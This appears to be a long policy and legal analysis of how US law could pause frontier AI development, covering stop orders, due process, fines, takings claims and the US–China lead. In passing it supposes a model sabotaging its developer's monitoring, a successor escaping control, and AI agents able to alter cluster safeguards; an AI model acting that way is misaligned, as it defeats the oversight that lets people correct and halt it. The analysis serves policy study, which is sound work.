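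To stop a training run, engineers cancel the job in the scheduler and lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. They also have to disable any software that automatically restarts failed runs and lock the checkpoints so that nobody can resume the run on other chips. If AI agents help manage the cluster, the lock must be outside any system the agents can change.

Revoking access takes more steps, because customers, employees and cloud partners may all be running the model. If the model works as an agent, the company must also cancel the passwords and permissions that give the model access to other people's systems. A hospital or power company that depends on the model may need time to switch to an older one. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider a graduated response, which could include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup.

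To isolate the weights, staff find every copy and move it to storage with no outside connection. The bill requires the company to preserve the weights, which investigators may need to find out what went wrong. The company must therefore keep guarding them against theft while the order is in force.

Developers cannot alter or turn off some copies of their models. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’* reports that a lawyer for Anthropic told a court that the company could not do so with a model the military had deployed. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the government offered no evidence against this claim. Government lawyers had defended sanctions against Anthropic by citing the risk that it might sabotage its software. A law that required developers to keep the ability to turn off every copy would create the access that worried the Pentagon.

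Foreign customers worry about this too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". Congress could instead place the duty on whoever runs a copy of the model and let officials send the order directly to them.

Nobody can recall weights once they are public. The developer can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, so it would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. The order also covers modified versions and new models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, but it binds only the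 same people.

### A model that speeds up research but has harmed no one

Suppose a company trains a model, lets only its own staff use it, and finds that it doubles the speed of their AI research. A slowdown that limits AI research automation would have to restrict this model, even though it follows instructions and has harmed no one.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an order against the model under the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal use, but would struggle to justify it. Faster research is not a catastrophic risk by itself. The Secretary would have to argue that the model will help build a successor that escapes control and kills more than 50 people. The bill's wording allows this argument, since the use of one frontier model can contribute to an incident involving another. But an order based on a prediction about a model that does not yet exist would probably fail in court unless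 the Secretary had evidence, such as signs that the current model was sabotaging its developer's monitoring.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover the model because the company does not offer it to anyone else and because no covered incident has occurred. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have much the same difficulty proving its case as under the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to persuade a judge before it could stop the research.

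| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes |
| Training | Yes | Not named among the possible measures | The reported power covers release and use |
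| Internal use of an unreleased model | Yes | No, unless officials widen the definitions | Probably |
| Could it stop the research model? | Only with evidence of a specific danger | No | Probably not |

### Why emergency orders cannot sustain a slowdown

Because each emergency order applies to one developer, holding five companies back for a year would take five provisional orders, five final orders and 15 renewals. The companies could challenge each final order and renewal in court. If a company showed that its safeguards had removed the imminent risk, the Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order against it, even if the company's research was advancing as fast as before.

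The evidence would also get weaker over time. A suspended model causes no new incidents, so officials would have to keep predicting what it would do if they lifted the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission once had the power to suspend trading in a stock for up to 10 days, and it issued one order after another to keep one stock suspended for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not keep repeating the order on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act does allow renewals, but a Secretary who copied the same finding every 90 days would risk a similar ruling.

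Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That would improve ordinary safety regulation, but a slowdown also has to restrain companies whose auditors have found no weaknesses.

A slowdown law needs a stop order tied to its own limits. The provision could read, "If a developer exceeds a limit under this Act, the agency may order it to stop the activity until it complies." If the law barred research with models less than nine months old, officials could stop that research by proving when the model's training ended, without having to forecast a disaster.

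### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing. The leading test for what process is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, how much an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. It ruled against him.

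A company usually loses less when it pauses training than when it withdraws a product, because customers who switch to a competitor may never return. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 45 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $216 million, and the company could reduce that loss by using the chips for something else. The risk of a mistaken order is high in both cases because tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable. The government's interest in acting before a hearing is strongest when the harm would be irreversible.

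The Supreme Court has often let officials act first if a hearing follows soon. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a power to halt dangerous surface mining immediately, partly because a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension, but a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave the suspension some independent support. An AI company might receive an emergency order without any independent body having examined the company first. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days are therefore probably acceptable for a paused training run, but harder to defend for a product that millions of people use.

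The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because it does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence or give reasons for rejecting its appeal. Anthropic's draft best protects against a mistaken order, since a judge decides first, but it carries the greatest risk that an order will come too late.

### Orders against companies the government dislikes

An administration could use a stop order to punish a critic. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Over the next few days, the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

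The US District Court for the Northern District of California held on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). It also held that the government had violated due process by not giving the company a proper chance to respond first, and had shown no urgency that would excuse this. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures. Days before the measures, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

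Courts may be slower to help a developer early in a case. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic failed to get the label suspended while a parallel case continued in the federal appeals court in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would also send its disputes to courts in Washington, which the California ruling would not bind.

The FRONTIER Act would make retaliation harder to hide, because the Secretary would have to give the company the evidence, send every order to Congress within three days, and publish final orders with limited redactions. But the Secretary serves the President and chooses the hearing officer. A company could go to court early to argue that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but the act does not clearly allow the same for a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. A retaliatory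 provisional order might therefore last 45 days without review. The act's rule against using other laws would not have stopped the measures against Anthropic, because the government based them on distrust of a supplier, not on catastrophic risk.

One remedy would be to require a judge's approval for the Secretary to suspend a model for more than seven days. Officials could still act within hours, and a company would not have to wait six weeks for an independent decision. Congress could also add: "A developer may at any time ask the court to suspend an order on the ground that the Secretary issued it to punish speech or favor a competitor."

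An administration can also help its friends by not issuing an order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary has no duty to respond even when a licensed auditor reports an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could require the Secretary, within three days of a referral, to issue an order or give Congress written reasons for not issuing one.

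## Penalties, courts and compensation

The penalties in a slowdown law have to outweigh the profit from breaking it, which could reach billions for a frontier developer. Apart from the Sanders–Casar ban, which carries up to 20 years in prison for some violations, the American laws and bills on frontier AI mostly punish developers for failing to file reports, breaking safety promises or defying emergency orders. Their fines still show what legislators consider a large amount.

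### The amounts in American laws and bills

A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. The last column compares each fine with that daily revenue.

| Law or bill | What it punishes | Fine | Prison | Who decides | Share of one day's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing documents or reports, false statements, breaking one's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None | A court, if the state attorney general sues | 0.6% |
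| New York RAISE Act | Breach of the act's duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | A court, if the state attorney general sues | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Operating unregistered, false registration, unpaid fees | $10,000 a day | None | A court, if the federal or a participating state attorney general sues | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, frameworks, reports and audits | Breach of those duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None | The same | 0.6% |
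| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Breach of an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal fine of up to $1 million | Up to 10 years if wilful | The federal court in Washington for civil fines; a criminal court for prison | 5.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, general duties | Breach of shutdown or reporting duties | Up to $2 million a day | None | Homeland Security Secretary, after a hearing | 1.1% |
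| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | Breach of an order | Up to $20 million a day | None | The same | 11% |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusing federal testing, or releasing a model without it | At least $1 million a day | None stated | Not stated | 0.6% or more |

The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers from building or running a frontier model without registering, but the specific fine for violating this rule comes to $3.65 million a year, which the company in the example earns in half an hour. Prosecutors might seek the general fine of $1 million a day instead, since the registration duty is in the same section of the bill, but courts usually apply the more specific provision.

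The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the opposite problem, because it sets a minimum fine but no maximum. It also does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. If it is criminal, prosecutors would have to prove to a jury how many days the violation lasted. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), which involved a gas company that had stored mercury without a permit, the Supreme Court held that a jury, not the judge, must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. The offense carried a fine of up to $50,000 a day, so the number of days was such a fact.

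Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a trivial violation or a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a late report, but in a slowdown, a fault in a company's compute meter could also be a technical defect. Thirty days is long enough for 100,000 chips at 40% utilization to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

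### What a fine has to outweigh

A company that cares only about money will break a limit if the profit exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the company in the example secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, the run takes 87 days, so a fine of $20 million a day, the highest amount in the table, would total about $1.7 billion.

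If having the better model first raises the company's revenue by 20% for six months, and half of the increase is profit after the cost of training, the company gains $3.25 billion. It would still profit even if it were certain to pay the fine. If it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to be about $75 million a day to remove the expected profit. These assumptions are illustrative, and a company that expected to gain only $500 million would stay within the limit. But shareholders may gain much more than the extra profit. If investors value the company at $1 trillion, a 1% rise adds $10 billion.

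Daily fines also give a company a reason to finish an illegal run sooner. With 400,000 chips, the same run would take about 22 days and the fine would fall to about $435 million. A fine per chip-hour avoids this, because the run uses about 208 million chip-hours however many chips it runs on. On the assumptions above, that fine would have to be about $31 per chip-hour, compared with a rental price of about $2.

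A fixed fine also suits companies of different sizes poorly. For a developer with revenue of $50 million a year, a fine of $1 million a day is about seven times its revenue. Congress could base the maximum on the company's revenue or on its gain from the breach. Federal criminal law already lets judges impose a fine of up to twice the offender's gain, unless calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much. A slowdown statute could extend that rule to civil cases: "A developer that exceeds a limit under this Act is liable for up to $40 for each excess chip-hour or twice its gain from the breach, whichever is greater."

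The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines might limit the fines such a law could impose. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose only crime was failing to report that he was taking the cash abroad, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offense. The Court has never settled whether the clause protects companies. If it does, a fine of several billion dollars would be easier to defend for a secret training run than for a late report, so the statute should keep the largest fines for breaches of the limit itself.

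No fine would deter a company that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead. Its managers might reasonably believe they could pay any amount, or that the government would want the model too much to punish them.

### Taking away the model and the chips

A law could take away what a developer gains from a violation instead of trying to set a fine to match it. In 2021 the photo company Everalbum settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled customers about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with those customers' pictures. A slowdown law could similarly require a developer to lock away any model it trained in breach of the limit, and treat each day of use as a new violation. This would work only if officials acted before the developer used the model to train other models or improve its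 methods.

Officials could also reduce the company's future computing allowance. Suppose a company with a million chips may use 5% of them, or 50,000, for research, but secretly uses another 7,000 for 90 days. It gains about 15 million chip-hours. If auditors catch half of such breaches, taking away two chip-hours for each one gained would only cancel the expected benefit, so the law might take three. The company would then lose about 45 million chip-hours, or all of its permitted research for 38 days. This penalty takes back time, which a company in a race wants most, and a rich company cannot pay money instead.

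Cutting off a company's supplies can hurt it much more than a fine, as the case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for selling American technology to Iran and North Korea. In 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American companies from supplying it. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Commerce lifted the ban that July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. President Trump had intervened on ZTE's behalf, which shows that a sanction this severe also gives politicians something to bargain with.

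For an American developer, the equivalent would be an order forbidding chipmakers and cloud companies to supply it. Losing its licence to train would have a similar effect on its research, but officials would usually have to hold a hearing first. Neither sanction should normally extend to inference for customers, since hospitals and government agencies may depend on the company's models and have done nothing wrong. Officials hesitate to use a penalty that could destroy a large company. Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A penalty that cuts the research allowance by a fixed amount is easier to use, so the threat is more credible.

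### Criminal liability for executives

Shareholders bear most of a corporate fine, while the executives who approved the breach may already have been paid for its success. A prison sentence falls on the people who made the decision. The FRONTIER Act would punish anyone who wilfully breaches an emergency order or directs, induces or procures a breach. This would cover a chief executive who tells engineers to keep a suspended model running, but not one who deliberately avoids finding out about a breach.

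Some older laws do not require prosecutors to prove knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat infestation in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to prevent it and had failed to. His fine was $250. Courts have since upheld short prison terms under the same principle, including three months each for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. A long sentence without proof of knowledge would be much harder to defend, and fear of one might drive careful managers out of the industry.

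A better model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed companies to certify their financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and wilfully certifying one can bring up to 20. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers: "Each quarter, the chief executive shall certify the developer's research chip-hours and the age of the models it used for research. Knowingly certifying a false figure is a crime." Having to sign would give chief executives a strong reason to check the figures with their staff.

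Under the FRONTIER Act, a court may never review a provisional order, so an executive might go to prison for breaching one that no judge had examined. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers for breaking wartime price controls, even though they could not dispute the controls at trial. But the dealers could have challenged the controls earlier, in a special court. The FRONTIER Act should let defendants challenge a provisional order at trial if they had no earlier opportunity.

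### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases like those that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right covered a hedge fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined for fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court's main reason was that a fine intended to punish is the kind of remedy that common-law courts imposed.

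The AI Kill Switch Act resembles the SEC's scheme in *Jarkesy* because the Homeland Security Secretary would hold the hearing, decide whether the company had broken the law, and set the fine. The Secretary's lawyers could cite *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules that, like a compute limit, had no equivalent at common law. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, but it treated the exception narrowly, and a developer facing a fine of $20 million a day would dispute that it applies.

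The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a safer design. According to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026), the FCC first sends a company notice of the apparent violation. The company replies in writing, and the FCC issues an order stating the amount of the fine. The company may then pay and appeal, or it may do nothing, in which case the government has to sue and a court hears the case from the beginning.

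On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this procedure by 8 votes to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the order survived because it was not binding, as the FCC could not collect the fine itself, charge interest on it or use its non-payment against the company in other proceedings. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* adds that the Court relied partly on the statute's explicit right to a jury. The Kill Switch Act gives no such right, but Congress could add one: "The Secretary may collect a penalty only by a civil action in which the developer may have a jury decide the facts anew."

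This safeguard slows enforcement. The FCC case began with news reports in 2018 that outsiders were misusing the location data of mobile phone customers. The FCC did not issue its orders until 2024, and no jury had heard the evidence by the time the Supreme Court ruled two years later. Even a faster case could easily take three years to reach a verdict. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $1.7 billion fine three years late is equivalent to paying only about $1.3 billion today. The company could also have sold the illegal model during those years.

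The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem in *Jarkesy* because the government has to sue for every fine. A jury would decide whether the company broke the law, and the judge could then set the amount, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Tull v. United States* (1987). But the regulator would depend on the Justice Department, which might have other priorities or instructions to leave a favored company alone. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could let an agency bring its own cases. The FRONTIER Act also lets participating state attorneys general sue over reports and audits, though a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. Only the federal Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

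### Stopping a breach before the trial

An injunction is much faster than a fine because a judge can grant one without a jury, within hours if necessary. The statute should therefore separate stopping the breach from punishing it. On the first day, the regulator would show a judge the chip records and ask for an order to halt the run, and a jury could consider the fine years later.

A party seeking a preliminary injunction ordinarily has to show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one. A regulator would struggle to show that about a company using 8% of its chips for research instead of 5%. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government agencies must meet the usual test too, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The FRONTIER Act provides otherwise for emergency orders but not for its other duties. A slowdown law could use similar words for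 its limits: "On proof that a developer is exceeding a limit, the court shall order it to stop, without proof of irreparable harm."

If the company ignored the judge, she could fine it for each further day of disobedience, again without a jury, as long as the fines were meant to make it comply and stopped when it did. Fines that punish past disobedience can require a jury. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union $52 million for repeatedly breaking a detailed injunction during a strike. The Supreme Court held that the fines were criminal punishment, so the union was entitled to a jury.

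### Whether a pause would take property

Developers would have their own claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A pause could leave companies with idle data centers and half-trained models. Even without a seizure, courts can treat a rule as a taking if it restricts an owner severely enough.

The most favorable rule for developers comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation which removes all economically valuable use of land is a taking, unless older principles of property law already forbade that use. A slowdown would rarely remove all valuable use of a developer's property. A company that can still sell inference has a valuable use for its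 data centers, and one with no model of its own can rent its chips to others. Chips and weights are also personal property, and the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

Owners have an even weaker claim under that rule when a ban is temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, but added that one lasting more than a year deserves special scepticism.

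Chips do not recover from a pause as land does. A 32-month pause would use up more than half of a chip's useful life if that life is five years, and an unfinished model may be obsolete when training resumes. A developer whose chips actually stood idle would therefore have a better argument for compensation than the landowners at Lake Tahoe had.

Courts would judge that argument by the general test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city stop the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. They would consider the rule's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

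The economic impact depends mainly on whether inference remains legal. Suppose a company with a million chips has to move 450,000 of them off research and finds inference customers for half of those. At $2 per chip-hour, the 225,000 left idle would cost it $10.8 million a day, or 22.5% of what the whole fleet could earn. The Supreme Court has accepted proportionally much larger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), it found no taking when a ban on brickmaking cut the value of a Los Angeles brickyard from about $800,000 to $60,000. The company would want the judge to consider only the half-trained model, whose value might fall to nothing, but in *Penn Central* the Court looked at the property as a whole.

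The arguments about companies' expectations are more evenly balanced. No American law limited training when companies bought most of their present chips, so they can argue that they relied on being free to use them. But their own leaders called for limits in September 2026, so it is harder for them to claim surprise over anything they bought later.

The character of the rule would favor the government if the rule applied to every frontier developer and aimed to prevent serious harm. In a close wartime precedent, the government ordered most American gold mines to close in October 1942 so that miners and equipment could move to more useful work. The order lasted until mid-1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had neither occupied nor used the mines. Judges may be less favorable to the government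 in peacetime, and an emergency order against a single company would look more like making one owner pay for a public benefit.

| Rule | Lucas claim | Penn Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit, with paid inference allowed | Very weak | Weak |
| Training ban for more than a year, with many chips idle | Weak | Moderate, because chips lose value quickly |
| Suspension of both training and inference | Stronger, but the chips can still do other work | Moderate to strong if it lasts |
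| Permanent ban on one kind of model | Weak: weights are personal property | Depends on what else the company can sell |

### When officials enter or take equipment

Courts tolerate physical intrusion much less. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, however small the owners' losses, because it took away their right to keep people out. Embedded auditors and resident inspectors would spend far longer on a developer's premises. The Court exempted health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a licence or other benefit, which is another reason to make auditor access a condition of a licence to train.

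In *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, the Court observed that seizing part of a crop and limiting production may cost a farmer the same, but only seizure is a physical taking. The same distinction applies to chips, so Congress could tell a company to leave 225,000 chips idle, but it would have to pay if it took them for government researchers.

A successful claim would not normally end the slowdown, because large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally cannot block a law. If five companies each had 225,000 idle chips for 32 months and won the chips' full rental value, the government would owe about $53 billion. Congress could reduce that risk by renting some of the idle chips for safety research, so that the public would get something for the money.

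## Foreign competitors, and when to start and end the slowdown

An American slowdown law would bind American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. Speaker Johnson objected to a moratorium, saying that losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications", as NEPM quotes him. According to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), President Trump withdrew a stronger draft of his June order on testing models, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

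People who argue this way may still think AI is unsafe. They think that whoever builds the most powerful systems will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and that an authoritarian government with that advantage would be a disaster too.

### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford and a former Under Secretary for Science at the Energy Department, argues more generally that national law cannot hold back frontier AI development. He accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI, for instance in hiring or medicine, but sees three constraints on regulating its development.

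- **Verification.** Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data center that trains AI looks like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can copy weights in seconds, and the main methods are public.
- **Self-interest.** Governments keep agreements while it is cheap to do so. Koonin points to decades of climate treaties that achieved far less than they promised. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat is greater, and cheating is easier to hide in a closed society than in an open one.
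- **Beneficial applications.** Giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries little. Giving up better AI means slower drug discovery and worse cancer diagnosis, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all press the government to end the restraint.

Koonin concludes that a rule that slows only the West is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He would instead make developers keep confidential safety records for officials to inspect, strengthen defenses against AI attacks, and fund research into how models work internally. He would seek treaties only on narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons, and make American leadership a goal in itself.

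His verification argument is stronger for small models than for frontier models. He writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", but the 69 million chip-hours in a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million at $2 each. Better methods will reduce that cost, so the argument will get stronger with time. The third constraint is weaker against a slowdown that leaves existing models on sale, because a radiologist would keep her current tools and wait longer for better ones, though patients could still die because of the wait.

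Self-interest is the hardest constraint to address. The AI Futures Project hopes China would follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe, but a statute can't depend on this. The project's main reply is that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down for a while even if China does not.

### How large the lead is

The project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Both figures are the project's own judgements, and it shows no calculation for the one-year estimate.

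Independent measurements support the first figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, used nine tests in five fields and put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind.

A single model can make the gap between American and Chinese AI look much smaller. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third in the world on one general index that month but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. It was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI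 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

All these figures describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Decisions about a slowdown depend on the second, which is a forecast. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that lawmakers should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed.

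The best attempt to estimate China's lag starts from computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by distillation, or training on American models' answers. ChinaTalk therefore expects China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had nobody to follow.

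That is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of one year, but it measures something slightly different. If American companies stopped developing new models, their existing ones would still be on sale, and Chinese companies could keep copying them until they caught up. Only after that would they have no better models to copy. A seven-month gap would last a year only if Chinese progress immediately slowed to about 58% of its current speed.

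*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without distillation, which it calls helpful but far from the main driver. The evidence on this is thin. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had linked three Chinese companies to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. Those figures don't measure how much the companies gained, and they come from Anthropic, which competes with those companies.

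The answer determines how much delay a slowdown can achieve. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and both countries now advance at the same speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China draws level | Delay to American AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 months |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 9 | 9 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 months |
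| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If China continues at full speed, the United States can delay frontier AI only by the length of its lead, however gradually it slows down. Amodei accepted this in September, writing that the lead over authoritarian states would limit how far democracies could slow down. But if Chinese progress depends on American progress, a moderate slowdown would delay frontier AI longer than a halt would.

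ChinaTalk expects that limits on American compute would use up only part of the lead, but that depends on how strict the limits are. If a sixteenfold compute advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. A company that had to cut the share of its chips used for research from half to 5% would have a tenth of the research compute, which shortens the lead by about 11 months. On these rough numbers, the AI Futures Project's compute ration would use up nearly all of the lead, though a milder one would not.

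Theft could also erase a lead that companies had raced to build. The AI Futures Project warns that American developers cannot yet keep out a foreign intelligence service, so China might get superhuman AI soon after they do. A slowdown that gave American developers time to improve security might leave the United States further ahead when its lead matters most.

### Development that moves abroad

Koonin's other objection is that a company that disliked its regulator could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He contrasts AI companies with banks, which can't escape supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank.

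A statute could prevent most relocation, but only if it clearly states that it applies abroad. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against job discrimination did not protect an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia, because Congress had not clearly applied the law abroad. Congress amended it that year to cover such workers. A slowdown law could include this sentence: "The limits in this Act apply anywhere in the world to a developer, to any company it controls, and to anyone it pays to do the work, on chips it owns or rents."

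AI rules could cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, as US sanctions on Iran have since 2012. Under those sanctions, the American parent pays the fine if the foreign company violates them. Rules for a developer that moves its headquarters abroad could follow US tax law, under which a company can still count as American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it and it does little business in its new country.

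Chips rented abroad need their own rule. The export rule of November 2026 exempts American companies that report monthly, so an American developer could rent chips in Malaysia for a run that it could not lawfully do at home. Congress could require that those monthly reports go to the slowdown regulator and that the rented chips count towards the company's limit.

Researchers could still resign and start a foreign company with foreign money. They would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed in the United States, and the Commerce Department could refuse to license the exports. That dependence gives American officials some of the leverage that bank supervisors have, as long as no other country makes equally good chips.

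### Keeping models from being copied

Securing a model's weights does not stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers (CNAS 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data copiers could collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Resellers in China offer access to the models through foreign servers. When a model writes software, the customer also sees each action it takes, and these actions are useful training data even without the reasoning.

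A slowdown law could require developers to identify their heaviest users and to warn each other about accounts they have closed for copying. It should also address a flaw in the nine-month rule, which would stop an American developer from doing AI research with its own new model while a Chinese competitor could buy access on release day and start at once. Congress could make developers delay the public release too. According to ChinaTalk, release delays would preserve the lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the public would lose early access, which was one of the rule's attractions.

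### Loosening the limit if a rival speeds up

The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. Congress can make a law depend on what other countries do. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required the President to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly.

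The clause needs a number for how large the lead must be, but few people want to name one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes partly from anxiety that meeting a benchmark won't relieve. For example, people cite China's electricity supply, although China lacks the advanced chips to make full use of it.

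A clause might read: "If two consecutive quarterly tests show that a country without comparable limits is less than three months behind, the agency shall raise the research share by half." Requiring two tests would prevent one impressive release from loosening the limit. If officials had relied on Kimi K3's ranking in July, they would have acted on a position it lost within two months. The tests should include private ones and compare foreign models with the best American models, both released and unreleased.

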